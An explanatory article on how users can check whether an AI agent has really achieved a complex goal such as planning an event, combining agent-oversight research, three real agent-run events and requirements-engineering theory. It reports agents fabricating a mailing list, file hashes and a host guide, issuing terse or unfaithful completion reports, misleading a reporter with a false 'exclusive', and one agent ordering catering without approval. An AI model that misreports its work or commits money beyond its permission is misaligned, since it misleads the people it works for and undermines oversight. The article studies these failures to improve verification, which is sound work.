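# Checking whether an AI agent has fully achieved a complex goal such as planning an event

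## The problem: an agent reports that the event is ready

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment account. Event planning is an obvious job for an agent because so much of it is administration, such as comparing venues, writing to caterers, chasing speakers and paying deposits. Half of the more than 600 meetings professionals in an American Express survey already use AI tools in their event work, according to AMI magazine's *M&E professional optimism at five-year high, says AMEX GBT*, though a tool that drafts an invitation does much less than an agent that books the room. When an agent finishes planning an event, it reports that the job is done, and the user has to decide whether to believe the report.

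*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses an event to show why it is hard to tell whether an agent has achieved a goal. The paper lists twelve problems that arise when people and agents have to understand each other, and one of them, labelled A5, is the question "Was the goal achieved?" In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to plan and run an event, then must check that the result meets every requirement, including the budget and the company's brand guidelines. The agent might have arranged no transport for guests from out of town, or scheduled sessions that clash. The example was hypothetical, but AI agents have since organised real events.

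Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why the user will struggle to confirm success. First, the request is complex. An event has many requirements, and a fault can lie between two of them even when each looks fine alone. For example, the hotel may have rooms and the venue a hall, but nobody has arranged transport between them. Second, the agent can only partly observe the world it works in. It knows a venue through a website and some emails. A confirmation email is better evidence that a person or program at the venue sent it than that the hall will be free, unlocked and set up for the right number of people on the day. The user often sees even less than the agent, because they rely on it for information about the venue.

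The same problem can occur in a much smaller task. Some of the same researchers went on to build Magentic-UI, an experimental interface in which a person can watch and steer an agent as it uses a browser. *Magentic-UI* (2025) refers to challenge A5 by its label and lists status indicators and answer verification among the aids for it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, then gave the interface to twelve employees of a large technology firm. One of the tasks was to have the agent add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, and one participant asked for garlic puffs and fries as well. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the live browser view right beside the log showed only two. Someone using an agent to plan an event would have no such live view of a caterer's orders.

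### Agent, brief, trace and report

Bansal and colleagues describe agents as systems that can observe their environment, invoke tools and communicate with other agents to solve problems. Engineers also distinguish the AI model from the software around it, which passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who test agents, treats the two as a single system to be tested. Unlike a chatbot, an agent carries out tasks itself. If a user asks a chatbot for a conference plan, the chatbot writes one, and the user makes the bookings and deals with any problems that come up. An agent makes the bookings, and an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards. A user who reads only the agent's final message hasn't seen these problems first-hand.

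The *brief* is the set of instructions that the user gave the agent, including limits and preferences. Writing a good one is hard. Two more of the twelve challenges that Bansal and colleagues list concern what the agent should achieve and which preferences it should respect. A *requirement* is a condition that the finished work must meet, whether or not the brief states it. Most users would think to write down a spending cap, but few would write down that a speaker cannot be in two rooms at once, or that a guest who lands at the airport needs a way into town. The two faults in Bansal and colleagues' example violate unwritten requirements like these. They are plausible partly because an agent could follow the brief to the letter and still commit both.

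As it works, an agent leaves a *trace*, a record of its steps and their results. Anthropic defines the trace as the complete record of an attempt, including every output, tool call, piece of reasoning and intermediate result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the information that an interface shows the user: the planned steps, descriptions and summaries of the actions, and perhaps some screenshots. This narrower trace is easier to read, but it misled the participant with the pizza. The complete record is better evidence, but it would be very long for a task that ran over several days and dozens of email threads.

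The *completion report* is the agent's own statement of what it has done and whether it has achieved the goal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) observes that many agents add such a summary at the end of a task. The agent writes the report after the work and chooses what to mention, whereas a trace builds up step by step during the work. The report is also the first thing users read when they return. Eight of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study spoke of leaving the agent to run while they did something else and reviewing the result later.

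Completion reports can be very short. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes to a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user had wanted the agent to update a particular pull request (a proposal to change a shared code base), which drew on a branch in a contributor's own copy of the code. The agent had instead uploaded its work to a new branch in the main code base, so the pull request wasn't updated. The one-word report gave the user no reason to check where the work had been uploaded.

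### Who or what can do the checking

A *verifier* is any person, program or model that decides whether the work meets a requirement. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an automatic verifier for agents that operate a browser. Their paper, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, represents a verifier as a function, *V*: (*g*, *τ*) → *R*. Here *g* is the user's goal in ordinary language, *τ* is the trajectory (the sequence of the agent's actions and the screenshots that followed them) and *R* is the set of possible verdicts, in the simplest case 0 for failure and 1 for success. The paper calls the question "did the agent actually succeed?" deceptively difficult, partly because the only sign of a failure may be a detail in one screenshot in the middle of a long run.

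The notation also shows a limit of such a verifier. Apart from the goal, its only input is the trajectory *τ*, which holds only what passed across the agent's own screen. If the agent misread a web page, a careful verifier can find the mistake by comparing the page with what the agent did next. But if the caterer misread an email, the trajectory may contain no evidence of it, and in that case even a flawless verifier would return a 1. This is Bansal and colleagues' second reason again, and it applies to an automatic checker as much as to a human one.

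Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that does not match the recorded state of the system. Both definitions come from testing, where the tester owns the database and can check it. For a conference, the relevant facts are spread across a hotel's booking system, a caterer's kitchen, a print shop's queue and the speakers' diaries, and the user has access to few of these. Some facts, such as whether the right lunch reaches the right person, do not exist yet when the agent makes its report.

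### An invented conference

The conference and prices in this example are fictional. A company wants a one-day conference for 80 of its customers and gives the whole job to an agent. The brief sets a budget cap of $40,000. Six speakers will present in two parallel tracks, with two sessions running at the same time in different rooms. Nine guests have sent in dietary requests, and 20 are coming from out of town. All materials must follow the company's brand guide, which sets rules for its logo, colours and wording.

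The agent works through the job and, some time before the day, returns this budget:

| Item | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---:|
| Venue | 12,000 |
| Catering (80 at $95) | 7,600 |
| Hotel | 4,200 |
| Audiovisual equipment | 5,200 |
| Speakers' travel | 4,500 |
| Print and signage | 3,000 |
| Transport | 1,800 |
| **Total** | **38,300** |

With it comes the completion report: "all done, $1,700 under budget".

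The individual prices are roughly realistic. *Global Business Travel and Events Prices Set to Stabilize*, a forecast from the business travel trade body GBTA, puts the average air ticket in 2026 at $708 and the average hotel night at $166. The invented budget allows $750 for each speaker's travel and an average of $210 for the hotel for each of the 20 out-of-town guests. The event as a whole is fairly expensive, at about $479 a guest compared with GBTA's average of $172 per attendee per day.

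The arithmetic is correct and easy to check. The seven lines add up to $38,300, which is $1,700 under the cap. This doesn't make the rest of the report more reliable, although a precise, correct figure can make the words "all done" look careful too. The total doesn't show whether each amount is an estimate from a website, a supplier's written quote or a paid invoice, or what each line covers. The catering line pays for 80 meals, but the conference has 80 guests and six speakers. If the speakers are to eat as well, their meals will cost another $570. The remaining $1,700 would easily cover that, but the user can only decide whether to add the meals after noticing that they aren't included.

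The table doesn't cover most of the brief. It omits the nine dietary requests, for example, and the catering line would still read $7,600 if the agent had never passed them on. These requests normally go into a banquet event order, which the University of South Alabama's *Events Management Glossary* describes as the outline of the menu, number of guests, special dietary instructions, room set-up and audiovisual needs for a catered function. The planner is responsible for reviewing and approving the order before the meal. Most hotels will accept one up to 72 hours ahead, and once the planner has signed, changes depend on availability and may cost extra. A person is supposed to check the details at this step, but an agent that handles the catering may well reach it before the user does. If the agent approves the order itself, the order will be recorded as reviewed even though no person has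 read the menu.

Transport does have a line in the budget, with $1,800 set aside for 20 people, or $90 each. In the most obvious version of the fault that Bansal and colleagues imagined, the agent forgot the out-of-town guests altogether, and this line would probably be missing. But the budget doesn't show whether the coach leaves the airport before the last flight lands. To find out, a user would need to compare the flight times with the coach booking.

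The schedule has two parallel tracks, so two sessions at the same hour don't necessarily clash. A clash might mean that one speaker is due in both rooms, which a simple program could detect from the timetable. It might also mean that the two talks most customers came for are on at the same time. No program can detect that from the timetable alone, and someone in the company who knows the customers is probably best placed to spot it. The brand guide also needs both kinds of check. A program could check that the logo on the signs is the approved file, but a person has to judge whether the wording sounds like the company.

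The user has a total that is under the cap, but only the agent's "all done" as assurance about the venue, the meals, the coach, the timetable and the signs. Rosset and colleagues count a task as finished if a reasonable user would consider it done, so checking the agent's claim requires working out what such a user would insist on for each item. Anthropic's guide lists programs, AI models and people as possible graders of an agent's work. Each could settle some of these points but would be guessing at others. The check also needs to take less effort than organising the conference again.

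## Three events organised by AI agents, checked against their goals

AI agents organised two events in San Francisco, in June 2025 and June 2026, and promoted one in Manchester in April 2026. The user in the invented conference example has to judge the conference before it takes place, but someone checking a real event can wait until it is over and compare what happened with what the agents reported.

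The agents in these three anecdotes ran on different models, people helped them a great deal, and most of the accounts come from the organisers or from an AI model summarising the record. The cases show some ways an event can differ from an agent's report of it, but not how often this happens. Researchers may be able to get better numbers for AI Village, the project behind the two San Francisco events. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith offers them more than a year of its transcripts and suggests that they find out which agents "over-report success the most".

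AI Digest, the charity that runs AI Village, gives a group of agents a shared goal and lets them work on it for days or weeks. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they coordinate in a group chat. Because a model can only take in so much text at once, each agent keeps written notes. About every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it should remember, then starts a new session with those notes. If a false statement gets into the notes, the agent will read it as established fact at the start of the next session.

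### A story for 100 people, San Francisco, 2025

In 2025, the agents chose their own goal, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives the organisers' account of the month that followed. Four agents worked for two hours a day. Three ran on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth was initially GPT-4.1, but o4-mini and then Claude Opus 4 replaced it, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of that page, which carries a warning about inaccuracies but also reproduces some staff messages. Viewers could write in the group chat at the time, and they used it both to help the agents and to send them on pointless errands.

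The goal set a number of guests but no budget, and the agents had no money. o3 took charge of finding a venue and made up a budget for the search. Over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began negotiating with one before finding out that it cost $7,500. A library in Oakland had a free room, but according to the model-written account, it closed at 5:30 on Saturdays and the agents had planned to start at 7. About a week before the event, staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park. The event had a venue because staff had lowered the requirement to one the agents could meet without money or a booking.

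o3 also told the other agents about a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up. It asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents. Viewers told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. When the agents came to believe that they had lost responses to their sign-up form as well, a staff member wrote that this was "categorically" incorrect. He thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses (made them up while presenting them as fact) and that the others had copied the claim into their notes. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the mailing list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

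Asking another agent would have been a poor way to check this claim, because that agent would have said the list was real with o3 as its only source. According to the model-written account, o3 also supplied hashes, which are codes computed from a file's contents to identify it, for files that weren't there. The account also says that o4-mini, which had just arrived, reported that the story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it.

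The agents also missed real sign-ups. Two days before the event, they thought nobody had confirmed, until Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found eight responses. Earlier, the agents had been sharing links to the form that led to error pages. Viewers discovered this and eventually taught the agents to paste a link instead of retyping it from memory.

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Larissa Schiavo describes hosting the event. Schiavo, who worked with a group that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, saw a tweet the day before and offered to run the evening. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied within 15 minutes with a time, a place and an expected attendance of 20 to 25. It also told her that the agents had a comprehensive host guide with step-by-step instructions. She wrote back three times, twice asking for the guide, without realising that the agents were offline. The guide never arrived. It did not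 exist, but nothing in the email gave Schiavo reason to doubt it. o3's claims were easier to dismiss because they included an offer to go to the park and read the story in person.

At 6:08 pm, with the event due to start at 7:00, Schiavo received the slides, two posters and a QR code that didn't work. According to AI Digest, the likely reason is that Claude Opus 4 used the wrong file when generating the code. A QR code looks much the same whether or not it leads to the right place, so this was a *silent defect*, a fault that isn't visible in the finished work. Anyone with a phone could have found it in seconds by scanning the code, but the agents had no phone and Schiavo had less than an hour before the start. She also brought her own satellite internet connection because mobile reception in Dolores Park is very bad. The live stream needed a connection, although the stated goal didn't include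 one.

The audience voted at three points on what should happen next in the story. After the first vote, Schiavo turned to the section they had chosen, and it made no sense. She wrote to the agents, who edited the slides while everyone waited, and the reading went on. According to the model-written account, the cause was a slide with missing content. Schiavo noticed several other dead ends in the deck. A person could have caught these beforehand by clicking through every path, but reading the slides from first to last might not have been enough.

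AI Digest puts attendance at 23 in its recap and about 25 on its model-written page, while Schiavo says "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. All of these are about a quarter of the 100 people in the goal, and very close to the forecast in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's email. The same email also mentioned a guide that never appeared. Schiavo already knew most of the people who came, and a host without friends interested in AI might have had a smaller audience.

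The guests also ate cheese pizza, which the agents had been trying to order for Schiavo without a credit card. The pizza was left over from a running group elsewhere in the park, and one guest told Claude Opus 4 that it hadn't ordered anything. A checker who looked only at whether there was pizza would have given the agents credit for it.

### A showcase with $1,000 and an organiser, San Francisco, 2026

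A year later, the agents got a looser goal and much more help. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reproduces the message that started the work on 8 June. The agents could organise any event that people could attend at a venue in San Francisco, and were asked to bring along as many excited people as possible. They had a budget of $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time, this time as an experienced event organiser. She would spend the money at their request and could push back on their ideas.

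Apart from that message, the page is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. Binksmith describes how the project works but not what happened that week. The details of the 2026 event are therefore less reliable than those of the 2025 event, whose host wrote her own account.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 began the work, and Claude Fable 5 joined them on the second day. By then AI Digest had closed the chat to viewers, and its staff normally send no more than a few messages a week, so most of the human help came from Schiavo. On the first day she suggested two venues, the agents chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement that afternoon. Newer models probably made some difference, but an organiser who knew two suitable venues and could sign for one would have shortened the search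 in 2025 as well.

The agents caught several of their own mistakes. They first had the venue on 29th Street, but Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that it should be 26th before the error reached the flyers. Fable 5 went through all the materials as an imaginary guest called Sam, who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found an activity where Sam would have got stuck, a sign with out-of-date times and a web page with broken code, and the agents fixed all three that day. The next day, Fable 5 found two critical faults in the print files, just before the deadline for changes. This is the best evidence in the three cases that agents can usefully check each other's work, though here they could open everything they were checking, unlike the 93-person list, which nobody could open.

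Some checks needed a person in the building. The day before the event, Schiavo went to The Fold and tested the slides, Wi-Fi, microphones, projector, QR codes and a web page that would show guests' contributions on a screen. Fable 5 then announced that the whole chain from a guest's phone to the database worked "in the actual room". An agent could have confirmed from its own computer that the page loaded, but not that a phone could reach it over the venue's Wi-Fi.

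Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended all access to the model in response to a US export-control directive. Staff told the other agents on the day of the event. Fable 5 had done much of the building and testing, so if its software had broken during the evening, the agent that knew it best could not have repaired it. Anyone reviewing the plan the previous afternoon, however carefully, would have assumed that Fable 5 would be available.

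More than 70 people had signed up, and 15 came. The sign-up figure was presumably an accurate count of people who said they would attend, so an agent could have quoted it truthfully on the Saturday morning, but it was a poor prediction of attendance. For this event the gap meant a quiet room, but a caterer would normally charge for the missing guests. At the invented conference's price of $95 a head, 55 absences would waste $5,225 of food.

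The agents' live performance also went worse than their tests had suggested. Two days earlier they had rehearsed a demonstration in which four of them spoke in turn, and Claude Opus 4.8 had called it "a textbook take". On the night, Opus was condensing its notes when Schiavo gave the cue for the welcome, and it took 69 seconds to respond. A human helper then pointed out that the agents had left out the command that turned their messages into speech, so they had to repeat their lines. Kimi K2.6 needed two prompts to deliver its part of the welcome and missed its turn in the demonstration. It later explained that it had been condensing its notes too. The rehearsal had taken less than two and a half minutes, so perhaps none of the agents had needed to condense their notes during it.

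The agents could perceive little of their own event. When a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was, Gemini 3.5 Flash said it was a utility knife, GPT-5.5 said cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 said a blank white rectangle. Their disagreement revealed the mistake, but a user with only one agent would have had a single confident answer. Agents that make this kind of mistake over a video link are also unlikely to notice that a sign is facing the wall or that a vegetarian has the wrong meal.

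The cake arrived reading "AI Village Feild Day". Claude Opus 4.8 joked that this was the humans' mistake, but AI Digest doesn't say whether the misspelling was in the order or came from the bakery. To find out, someone would have to compare the order with the cake. The conference's printed signs need the same kind of check, because a sign at the door can be wrong even if the agent's file was correct.

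Afterwards, staff asked each agent for one thing that had gone well and one to improve. The agents were frank about the missed cues, and one asked for a proper way to see the room next time. But staff had directly asked them to name a fault, and an agent writing a completion report doesn't usually get that request.

### The meetup promoted by Gaskell, Manchester, 2026

The Manchester event was a free evening of talks on 1 April 2026 about OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. OpenClaw Manchester (2026), the meetup's website, describes it as organised and coordinated "entirely by Gaskell", an OpenClaw agent also listed among the speakers as organiser and host. The goal was presumably to hold the evening the site advertises, with a keynote, several short talks, a question session with Gaskell and a raffle at a city-centre hotel.

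Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter before the event. Semafor reports that seven agents were organising the meetup under the supervision of three humans. The word "entirely" on the website therefore leaves out six other agents and three people, and the event shows little about how well an agent can organise one alone. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said that he was still experimenting. Gaskell used OpenClaw with Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the company's models.

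Gaskell had offered the reporter an exclusive story. The reporter asked whether other reporters had received the same offer, and they had. Gaskell then refused to name them, saying its media list was confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell handed over the names and some of the emails. Nazir told Semafor that the agents didn't know the difference between a public and a private conversation.

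The reporter also learned from the logs that another agent had placed a catering order for £1,426 (about $1,900) without approval and had lost its email access as a result. Someone on the team must have noticed the order earlier, but the reporter found out by asking for the trace, after an exchange in which Gaskell had been choosing what to disclose. Handing the whole trace to a stranger was also a fault, because it exposed other people's correspondence.

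This fault differs from the phantom mailing list and the broken QR code because the agent really did place the order, and an event may well need catering. If the food had arrived and everyone had enjoyed it, a check of the finished event would have counted the catering as a success, even though the agent had broken a rule about who may commit the money. In San Francisco the agents had little opportunity to do this, because they had no money in 2025 and Schiavo held the money in 2026. The brief for the invented conference caps the spending but doesn't specify whether the agent may sign a catering contract without asking. A user who assumed that it would ask might not find out about the contract until the invoice arrived.

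Going by the advertised lengths of the talks on the website, no sessions overlap between the keynote at 7:00 and the question session at 8:05, although the last three speakers have no time to change over. The timetable doesn't show whether the speakers arrived. The site also has a banner announcing that the event "is happening NOW!", but a program can switch on a banner at a set time whether or not the event is taking place. Semafor wrote about the meetup before it took place, and the site is an advertisement, so neither shows how many guests came or what they ate.

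### The three events compared

| | AI Village, 2025 | AI Village, 2026 | Manchester, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person | Hold an event at a San Francisco venue and bring as many people as possible | Hold a free evening of talks about OpenClaw |
| **Models** | o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro; GPT-4.1, then o4-mini, then Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6; Claude Fable 5 until the day of the event | Seven agents; Gaskell used a model from Anthropic |
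| **Human help** | Staff, viewers in the chat, a volunteer host | An experienced organiser for a week, helpers on the night | Three human overseers |
| **Control of money** | Agents had none | Organiser spent up to $1,000 at the agents' request | An agent could place an order without approval |
| **What the agents reported** | A budget, a 93-person mailing list, a guide for the host | A clean rehearsal, a working system in the room | An "exclusive" for a reporter; the website credits Gaskell with all the organising |
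| **What happened** | No budget, list or guide existed; QR code failed; 23 to about 25 guests | System had passed its test at the venue; agents missed cues; 15 guests from over 70 sign-ups | Several reporters had the same offer; seven agents and three humans took part; one agent ordered £1,426 of catering without approval |
| **Who found the discrepancy** | Viewers and staff (list), host (guide, QR code, story) | Agents (address, print files), organiser and a helper (missed cues), a guest (what agents could see) | Reporter (repeated offer, catering order in the logs); the team had already acted on the order |
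| **Evidence** | AI Digest's recap and Schiavo's own account | Staff message and a model-written summary from AI Digest | Semafor, before the event, and the meetup's website |

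## What counts as fully achieved: the outcome, the budget and the brand guidelines

In the invented conference, the agent's "all done" could mean that the plan is complete, with a venue, a caterer, a hotel and a time for every session. It could also mean that the agent has made the bookings and the suppliers have agreed to them. A third meaning, that the event took place as the user wanted, can't be true yet because the agent reports before the event.

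Each of these can be true while the next is false. A complete plan may put 20 guests in a hotel that has since filled up. Even if the agent finds another hotel and books everything else on the list, the guests may miss the first session because their coach breaks down. The agents behind the 2026 showcase in San Francisco had a venue, a tested system and more than 70 sign-ups, but only 15 people came.

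The user asked the agent to plan and run the event, so the job is finished only when the event has succeeded. Before then, the agent can truthfully claim at most that it has made the bookings, and its report needs to distinguish those from bookings it has only planned. For example, it could say that the venue and the caterer have signed but the hotel has only sent a quote, so the user knows what to check.

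### Checking against the brief and against the need

Software engineers have a similar problem with programs that meet every written requirement but still disappoint the people who ordered them. They distinguish *verification* from *validation*. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, give the developer's question for verification as "Am I building the product right?" and for validation as "Am I building the right product?"

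Verifying the conference means comparing it with the brief: a total under $40,000, six speakers, two tracks and nine dietary requests. To validate it, someone would ask whether it is the event the company needed. Suppose the company is holding the conference because customers have complained that they never meet its managers. A day of excellent technical talks with a 20-minute lunch could match the brief on every point and still waste the $38,300 spent on it, because customers would have little time to meet the managers.

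Boehm's formal definition of validation is narrower than the question of whether the product is the right one. It describes an evaluation at the end of development to ensure that the software complies with its requirements. If those are only the written requirements, a conference with no transport from the airport would pass as long as nobody had written transport down. It would still be the wrong product, because guests couldn't reach it.

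Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, splits verification and validation into two checks each. Applied to the conference, they look like this:

| Check | Question for the conference |
|---|---|
| Verification 1: the work meets its specification | Did the agent send the orders and make the bookings in the plan? |
| Verification 2: the specification meets the requirements, if the stated facts hold | If the suppliers do as they promised, will these bookings produce the event in the brief? |
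| Validation 1: the requirements are complete | Does the brief contain everything the company wants from the day? |
| Validation 2: the facts are right and complete | Do the suppliers, guests and building behave as the plan assumes? |

According to Easterbrook, the first check is entirely objective if the specification is precise enough, and a program could do it. A program could also do the second, but only if someone writes down the requirements and the facts just as precisely. That is hard and perhaps expensive, so people usually do the second check by hand, if at all. Validation is always subjective, because people can disagree about what is true of the world or what they need.

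So no single verifier can establish that a goal was "fully achieved". A program that compares the agent's sent emails with its plan could do the first check perfectly and still leave the other three undone.

### What the agent did and what follows from it

The second check in Easterbrook's list has an exact form. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), and *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives it as

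*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

*R* is the requirement, a condition the customer wants to be true in the world. *S* is the specification, which describes what the machine must do where it interacts with the world. *K* stands for the domain assumptions, facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so *R* must follow logically from *K* and *S*. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) adds that *R* must follow without any further knowledge of the world, so anything else the argument relies on has to go into *K*, where people can see and question it.

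In Jackson's example of a lift, the customer wants the car to come when someone presses the button, but the program that controls the lift can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors. This works because the car rises when the motor runs upwards and a sensor comes on when the car is near a floor. An agent that plans an event is in a similar position. It can send messages, fill in forms and make payments, but the user wants lunch served. Zave makes the point more strongly in her own short account of the 1997 paper, where she says that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

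Take the nine dietary requests:

- *R*: each of the nine guests receives a lunch that meets their request.
- *S*: the agent sends all nine requests to the caterer and obtains written confirmation of each.
- *K*: the caterer delivers what it confirmed.

*R* doesn't follow. If the caterer delivers exactly what it confirmed, nine special meals arrive at the building, perhaps in a stack with 71 others, but someone still has to give each one to the right person. *R* follows once *K* also includes a second assumption, that the people who serve lunch know which meal is whose, and a third, that each guest described their diet correctly on the form.

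The agent can confirm *S* from its own mailbox. It can find some evidence for the first assumption, such as reviews of the caterer, but it may not know who will be serving, and it can't ensure that the caterer's van starts. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses Zave and Jackson's definitions for students, calls an event like the van starting an unshared action, meaning one that happens in the environment without the machine taking part. Most of what guests would remember about a conference consists of such actions.

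The formula also matches the three meanings of "all done". The plan is complete when the agent has found an *S* that would produce *R*, given *K*. Once the agent has made the bookings, it has carried out its part of *S*. The event has gone as wanted when *R* is true. An agent that has carried out *S* and reports that *R* is true is relying on *K*, usually without saying so.

Easterbrook describes an accident in which an assumption of this kind failed. Reverse thrust helps an aircraft stop after landing but is dangerous in the air, so the requirement was that it should work only while the aircraft was moving on the runway. The control software couldn't sense that directly, so its specification used pulses from the wheels, assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw.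 The computer failed to detect the landing, reverse thrust would not engage, and the aircraft overshot the runway, killing two people. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed. The software had met its specification, so checking it against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

A caterer's confirmation, like the pulse from the wheels, usually accompanies what the user wants. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives three possible repairs for when *R* doesn't follow. The first is to strengthen the specification, for example by having the agent ask the caterer to put a name on each special meal. The second is to strengthen the assumptions, which for a conference would mean finding out more, such as who will serve the food and whether they will have the list. The third is to weaken the requirement and promise only that the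 buffet will include vegetarian and gluten-free food. AI Digest's staff used the third repair in 2025 when they told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

Removing an assumption altogether tends to be expensive. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, which prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. They suggest that steel walls that rise when the light turns red would remove the need to rely on drivers. The equivalent for the conference is a second caterer on standby, which could cost up to another $7,600 when only $1,700 is left. Their more practical advice is to consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. A late sandwich delivery may not justify any precaution, but if a guest has a severe nut allergy, it is worth phoning the kitchen and having the guest's name put on their box.

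Godfrey and colleagues also warn that the formula is only a guideline, because *K* and *R* describe a world that never behaves exactly as anyone models it. The agent can't use it to prove beforehand that lunch will go well. But an agent could list the assumptions behind its "all done", and a user who reads "this relies on the venue's staff handing out the special meals" might know that the venue doesn't provide staff.

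### Hard requirements, soft requirements and a cap of $40,000

A definite test shows whether a *hard requirement* is met, while a *soft requirement* is met to a degree, and someone has to judge whether that degree is enough. The idea of a soft requirement goes back to the "softgoal", which John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon introduced in 1992 to describe qualities of software such as usability. S-Cube, a research network on software services, defines softgoals as lacking clear criteria in advance, so the people involved judge whether the result meets them sufficiently. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes call a softgoal "satisficed" rather than satisfied, meaning that the result is good enough.

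The budget looks like the clearest hard requirement in the brief. The test is whether the total is at most $40,000, and $38,300 passes. But suppose the caterer adds a 20% service charge, which comes to $1,520 on a catering bill of $7,600, and the venue's invoice includes a 5% tax, or $600 on $12,000. Whether the agent has kept to the cap now depends on what the cap includes:

| What the user meant the cap to include | Total (US dollars) | Against the cap |
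|---|---:|---:|
| Quoted prices only | 38,300 | 1,700 under |
| Quoted prices and venue tax | 38,900 | 1,100 under |
| Quoted prices and service charge | 39,820 | 180 under |
| Everything on the invoices | 40,420 | 420 over |

The sums are correct in every row, so checking the addition won't show which row the user had in mind. A finance department that has to pay the invoices would probably mean the last one, while a manager whose company accounts for tax separately might mean the third. The agent reported "$1,700 under budget" based on the first row and didn't mention the others.

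Jackson says words such as "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different speakers, and even to one speaker at different times. *A Never-Ending Story* repeats a dialogue from Zave and Jackson's paper to show that formal notation doesn't remove the problem. In the dialogue, Able writes a logical rule under which anyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enrol, and Able replies, "But that's what I mean by student!" An agent could also defend its total by appealing to its own definition, but the company would still need another $420.

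Jackson recommends building a description from a few terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, and defining everything else from those. For example, "uncle" and "niece" can be defined using only "male", "female" and "parent". "Flight" is a bad starting point for an airline's system, because it isn't clear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "Budget" is a bad starting point for a conference. "All the money that leaves our account because of this event" is clumsier, but two people looking at the same bank statement would mostly agree on it. "Guest" also needs a definition, since the agent ordered lunch for 80 guests and 86 people will be in the building.

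A budget cap is a hard requirement only once someone has specified what it covers. Here the user could add "including tax and service charges" to the brief. Users can't reasonably be expected to define every word, but an agent that has seen a caterer's terms has reason to ask whether the cap includes those charges.

Even a well-defined cap doesn't distinguish between a conference that costs $39,990 and an equally good one that costs $31,000, since both meet it. A user who would have liked to save the $9,000 may feel that the agent did a poor job, even though it met the requirement in full. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) points out that Zave and Jackson's formula contains no information for comparing two solutions that both satisfy the requirements. Later versions of the formula add softgoals and preferences to make that comparison possible.

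### Taking a brand guide apart

The company's brand guide contains both hard and soft requirements. Suppose the logo must be at least 30 millimetres wide, two shades of blue must match given colour codes, the writing should be "friendly and plain", and everything should support the company's message that it wastes nothing.

The logo's size and the colour codes are hard requirements that a program can check in the artwork file. The blue on a printed sign also depends on the printer, the ink and the material, so someone may have to look at a proof. Unless the guide gives a tolerance, whether the match is close enough is partly a matter of judgement.

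"Friendly and plain" is a softgoal. One way to make it testable is to find measurable conditions that approximate it. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) argues that engineers should expect to derive such conditions from softgoals as part of their work, not receive them ready-made. For this guide, the conditions might be that sentences have at most 20 words, that the text addresses the reader as "you", and that it avoids a list of jargon. An agent could check every sign and email against these rules in seconds and catch some bad writing. But a text can pass them all and still be unfriendly, as in "You are late. You cannot come in."

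Whether the event fits the company's message is harder to measure. If the caterer serves 80 lunches in individual plastic boxes, the event will contradict the company's claim that it wastes nothing, even if every logo is the right size. The brand guide probably doesn't mention lunch boxes, and nobody would think to check the catering against it. But a person who cares about the message would notice the boxes at once, and an AI model might too, if asked about the catering as well as the signs.

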